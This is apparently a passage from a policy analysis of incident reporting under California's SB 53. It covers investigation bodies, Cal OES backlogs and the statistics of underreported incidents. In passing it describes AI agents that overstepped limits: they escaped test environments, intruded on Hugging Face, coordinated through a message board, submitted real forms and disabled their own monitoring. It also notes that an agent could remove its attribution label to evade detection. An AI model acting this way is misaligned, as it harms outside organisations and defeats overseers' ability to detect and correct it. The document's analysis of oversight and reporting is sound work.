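The remaining step is to tell other developers. According to the Future of Life Institute, the agreement to share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum covers exploitable flaws, threats of unauthorised access or manipulation, and capabilities of concern. A gap in a test environment could count as an exploitable flaw. It is less clear whether the agreement covers a company's failure to act on its own early warnings, which may be the most useful lesson of the summer.

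### GovAI's proposals

GovAI argues that current rules do not reliably lead to any of this. Even the EU's rules, under which OpenAI notified the authorities, do not require an independent outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons with the industry. GovAI proposes requiring independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. Developers would also plan how to fix their failures, someone would check that they had fixed them, and the lessons would go to the whole industry.

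Cal OES could investigate every incident that required an urgent notice, plus a few other reports chosen at random. The random selection would help it check whether routine reports are accurate, which it couldn't do by investigating only the urgent incidents. If investigators examined 10 of 50 routine reports and found that three had seriously understated what happened, Cal OES would have reason to distrust the other 40.

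GovAI also wants more reliable agent attribution, which means establishing whose agent did something. Hugging Face could describe its intruder in July but could not name the developer. Agents could carry a signed label that any website could read. This would work for the visa applications, where the model hid nothing, but an agent trying to evade detection might remove its label. It would be more dependable for developers to keep network records that their agents cannot alter, and to search them when a victim supplies an address and a time. Without attribution, Cal OES could also count a victim's report and a developer's report of the same intrusion as two incidents.

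Governor Newsom recently signed two California bills on independent AI assessment. According to the Governor of California, SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Registered auditors could check whether a repair had worked. They would be less suitable as investigators if most of their income came from the same few developers.

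### The Chemical Safety Board

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion in West, Texas, is a useful model because it finds causes without punishing anyone. Federal law lets its investigators enter a site, question witnesses and subpoena records. The board cannot impose fines, and nobody may use its conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. Regulators who want to penalize the company must make their own case. The board publishes a report on each accident, addresses recommendations to named organizations and records how each one responds.

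Wei and Heim write in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that systems rarely manage both to learn from incidents and to hold companies responsible, because the two goals call for opposite designs. The board deals with this conflict by pursuing only learning, and it can use its subpoena power on companies that will not cooperate. METR and Redwood Research had no such power at OpenAI.

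The board has two weaknesses as a model for AI. It can only make recommendations, and it closed its request to the fire department in West as unacceptable or unanswered. GovAI's mandatory repair plans would be stronger if another body, such as the Attorney General, enforced them. The board is also slow. It published its final report on West almost three years after the explosion, and in that time an AI developer might replace a model several times. An AI investigator should therefore publish its first findings within about two months and leave the full history for later.

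Staffing would be difficult at first. Wei and Heim describe incident investigation in AI as immature, and there is no settled method for determining why a model did something. Early investigations would be most reliable on ordinary questions, such as who saw which alert and what the agent could access.

### The annual report

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an anonymised annual report on the incidents it has reviewed since the preceding report. The report must leave out trade secrets, other sensitive details, and anything that another law prohibits the agency from disclosing.

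As of July 2025, the bill would have required the Attorney General to publish a combined summary of incident and whistleblower reports, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Cal OES's report needs to cover only incidents. The act does not expressly require the agency to publish it, although the agency posts many similar documents on its *Reports to the Legislature* web page.

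If the report lists no incidents for 2026, this would mean only that Cal OES had reviewed no event that it counted as a critical safety incident. Perhaps none occurred, but developers might also have failed to notice incidents, their lawyers might have decided that the events did not qualify, or a company might have broken the law. A developer's report could also have arrived too late, since a developer that discovered an incident on 20 December would have until 4 January to file. Nor would the lack of incidents show that models had stayed inside their test environments, because state officials placed even the Hugging Face breach below the threshold.

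California recently had another official count of zero that turned out to be wrong. State agencies must report each year on their use of "high-risk" automated systems for making decisions. They reported none in 2025 and six in 2026, including some they had failed to report the year before (Johnson, 2026, *California admits using high-risk AI*).

Without a change in the law, Cal OES could make a count of zero incidents more informative by adding how many reports came from developers and from the public, how many it judged to be below the threshold, and how many were still awaiting review. Fourteen reports below the threshold, for example, would at least show that people were using the portal, while no reports at all would suggest that the threshold was too high or that companies were not reporting. More detail would help readers guess which company an incident came from, but these totals should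 be safe to publish.

### The after-action backlog

Since 1993, California law has required Cal OES to complete an after-action report on each declared disaster, covering what went well, what went badly and what should change. The agency has usually delivered these reports late. California Assembly's *AB 2475* (2026), a bill analysis from May, records that 23 were still in progress, some dating back to 2017. LAist's *Why California is years late on mandated disaster reports* says that since 2017 Cal OES had finished only six of the more than 100 reports due.

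The delays may have contributed to deaths. During fires in Sonoma County and southern California in 2017, officials sent crucial evacuation messages only in English, in areas where many people spoke it poorly. A year later, Butte County also sent its alerts only in English during the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. According to LAist, the State Auditor argued that a timely report on the 2017 fires could have influenced Butte County's preparations. Nobody can prove that the delays led to deaths, because the county might have ignored the advice and the deaths had many causes.

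The 2019 audit examined three reasons for the backlog: local agencies that did not supply information, too few staff, and uncertainty about when the 180-day limit started. The same people wrote the reports and worked on new disasters, so each emergency delayed the report on the last one. Cal OES counted the 180 days from the end of an emergency declaration, and some declarations stay open for years for reasons such as federal funding. The state was still waiting for a report on the emergency the governor had declared in 2015 over dying trees.

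AB 2475, which Newsom signed in September 2026, requires Cal OES to review the public safety response within 180 days of an emergency declaration and the recovery within 180 days of the emergency's end, with yearly recovery updates in between. Cal OES must also release a public version of both reports, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2475* (2026). This settles the argument about deadlines, but the law does less about local agencies' reports. The May version would have required those reports within 120 days of a local declaration. The final law gives local agencies until 120 days after the state emergency ends, which may be years after Cal OES must finish its review of the response. A separate state regulation sets an earlier deadline for local reports, but it was already in force while the backlog grew.

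The bill analysis estimated the cost at about $2.2 million a year for eight more staff. An AI report would be much smaller, and because it is due on a fixed date each January, there could be no dispute about when the deadline starts running. But the other two causes of delay could easily recur. Cal OES would depend on developers for information, as it depends on counties, and the analysts who should write up an AI incident may be busy with the next one. The after-action law would apply only if an AI incident led the Governor to declare a state of emergency. After smaller incidents, nobody has to report what Cal OES should do differently.

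### How much a year without reports can prove

A zero in the annual report still carries some information, and a standard calculation shows how much. It assumes that incidents follow a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently of one another and at a constant average rate. If the expected number of incidents in a year is λ, the chance of having none is e<sup>−λ</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of λ at which a year without incidents would have only a 5% chance:

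e<sup>−λ</sup> = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3

Even if developers detect and report every incident, a year with no incidents is compatible with an average of up to about three a year.

Now suppose that developers detect and report only a fraction *p* of incidents, and that each incident has the same independent chance of being among them. The expected number of reports is then *p* × λ, so the bound becomes

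λ ≈ 3 / *p*

At *p* = 0.2 the bound is 15 incidents a year. *p* can be this low even when developers act in good faith. If they notice half of all incidents, decide that 60% of those qualify, and report 70% of the ones that qualify, *p* is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21.

Other fields have very different values of *p*. An estimated 91% of aircraft collisions with wildlife are reported, which would give a bound of 3.3. For side effects of medicines, Hazell and Shakir's *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% went unreported. A reporting rate of 6% would give a bound of 50. A bird strike often leaves a dent in the aircraft, while a side effect can look like part of the illness or seem too minor to matter. A quiet intrusion by an AI agent is probably more like the side effect.

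The Poisson assumption fails in at least two ways for AI. Copies of a model share its faults, so incidents come in clusters. Suppose each fault produces ten incidents before anyone repairs it. With perfect reporting, a year without reports puts the upper bound at about three faults, or 30 incidents. If only 20% of incidents are reported (*p* = 0.2), the bound depends on how reporting fails. If each incident has its own chance of being reported, all ten will go unreported only about 11% of the time (0.8<sup>10</sup>), and the bound is about 34 incidents. If developers either find a whole cluster or miss it entirely, it rises to 15 faults, or 150 incidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated through a shared message board, so it would be wrong to treat them as 700 independent events.

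The average rate is also unlikely to stay constant. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect incidents to become more frequent and more consequential as models improve. From a low incident count in 2026, the Legislature would learn about that year's models, some of which developers will have replaced by the time anyone reads the report.

### Estimating what goes unreported

Cal OES could estimate *p*, the share of intrusions that developers report, if two sources reported separately. Suppose developers report 12 intrusions in a year, affected organisations report 10, and four appear on both lists. Developers reported four of the 10 intrusions on the organisations' list, which suggests that *p* is about 0.4 and the true total is about 12 / 0.4 = 30.

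Ecologists count fish with the same method, by marking some and seeing how many turn up in a later catch. The method assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. Spectacular intrusions will probably appear on both, so the true total could well be higher than 30. The method also does not cover incidents with no outside victim, such as an agent disabling its own monitoring.

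A developer could stage some escapes and see how many its monitoring catches. If it caught 12 of 20, its detection rate would be about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 81%. This would be a better basis for *p* than a guess, although real escapes may be harder to catch than staged ones, and the exercise cannot measure whether the company would report what it found.

### Counts need a denominator

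A count of incidents means little without a measure of how much the models were used. Suppose developers report six incidents in one year and 12 in the next, while the hours their agents work rise from 2 million to 12 million. The number of incidents has doubled, but the rate has fallen from three per million hours to one.

Agent-hours are easy to record but make slow models look safer, since a model that works twice as fast has twice as many chances to cause trouble in an hour. Counting tasks avoids this, but one task may take a minute and another a week. The best measure would include only work in which an agent could have reached an outside system. Few public accounts give both the number of incidents and the amount of work. Anthropic's search in July is an exception. It found three intrusions in about 141,000 test transcripts, or about 21 per million. That rate is rough, because a single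 intrusion can span several transcripts and the search missed a fourth intrusion.

Developers should also report tests separately from ordinary use. Because OpenAI's rates differed a hundredfold between test conditions and the ChatGPT setup, a combined rate would depend mostly on how much of the data came from tests. A company could halve its apparent rate by doubling the hours its models spend answering harmless questions. SB 53's form collects no usage figures, but Cal OES could ask large developers to include them in their periodic summaries of risk from internal use.

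Better monitoring can increase the number of reports even when incidents fall. Suppose a developer reports every incident it notices. In one year it has 40 incidents and notices 10% of them, and in the next it has 20 and notices half. Its reports rise from four to ten while its incidents fall by half. Ranking companies by reported incidents would penalize this developer for improving.

Something like this happened in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic and Meta disclosed intrusions of their own within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, as Axios reported. At least one of Anthropic's dated from January, so the run of announcements came partly from a search through old records. The annual report should count incidents by the month they happened as well as the month the developer found them. A shrinking gap between the two dates would be a fairly good sign that monitoring had improved.

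### What medicine learned from passive reports

Drug regulators have worked with incomplete reports for decades. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues describe adverse-event systems as passive surveillance, in which an agency collects what doctors, companies and patients send it. They recommend similar reporting for AI because many risks appear only after release, when developers know far more about their products than regulators do.

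Passive reports can reveal a rare danger quickly. The United States licensed a vaccine against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea, in August 1998. By July 1999 the national reporting system had received 15 reports of vaccinated infants with a dangerous bowel obstruction. Health officials suspended use of the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Fifteen reports could not show how large the risk was, because some infants develop the obstruction without the vaccine. Researchers had to compare vaccinated infants with others to estimate the risk, which they put at around one extra case per 10,000.

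Reports can also increase without any increase in danger. In 2007 a manufacturer changed the inactive ingredients of a thyroid drug sold in New Zealand but kept the active ingredient the same. The country's monitoring centre had received 14 reports about the drug in about 30 years, then received more than 1,400 in the 18 months after the change. News coverage probably explains much of the increase.

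The same is probably true of AI reports. Three reports of agents that filled in real forms after a practice page failed would justify warning every developer, but they could not be used to estimate how often this happens. A thousand reports prompted by a television programme might add no new information.

Gailmard and colleagues would at first make reporting mandatory only for narrowly defined, severe events and keep it voluntary for milder ones, because broad or ambiguous duties could discourage participation and fill the system with poor data. This would be easier on Cal OES than GovAI's mandatory near-miss reports, but because there are only about five frontier developers, it might leave the agency with almost nothing to learn from. A two-tier threshold of clearly described events would address much of their concern about ambiguity.

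### Questions for the first two years

If California widened the threshold and asked for causes in coded fields, two years of reports could probably answer these questions:

- **Does the same failure occur at more than one developer?** Two detailed reports could be enough.
- **Who finds incidents first?** Cal OES could count how many came to light through the developer, the affected organisation or somebody else.
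- **How long does discovery take?** Twenty or thirty reports would give a rough median, once the form asked for the date of discovery.
- **Do repairs last?** Investigators could see whether a failure returned at the same company after it had carried out its plan.

Legislators would still be unable to answer some of the questions they most want to ask, such as whether AI is becoming safer. If reports rose from four in one year to eight in the next, the increase could easily be chance. With an unchanged rate, at least eight of the 12 would fall in the second year about 19% of the time. Clustering would make such swings more common, and changes in monitoring and usage would make the trend even harder to interpret. A ranking of developers would be even less reliable, because it would divide the same few incidents among five companies that monitor their models differently.

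The reports also could not show how likely a catastrophe is. Ten years without one would show, with 95% confidence, only that catastrophes happen no more than 0.3 times a year on average, or about once every three years, and only if the models had stayed much the same throughout. Experts would have to estimate the risk by other means, such as testing what models can do and how well their safeguards hold.

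The effect of SB 53 itself would be hard to isolate. The act has covered every frontier developer since January 2026, wherever an incident's victims are, so researchers would have no comparison group like the one they had for data-breach laws.
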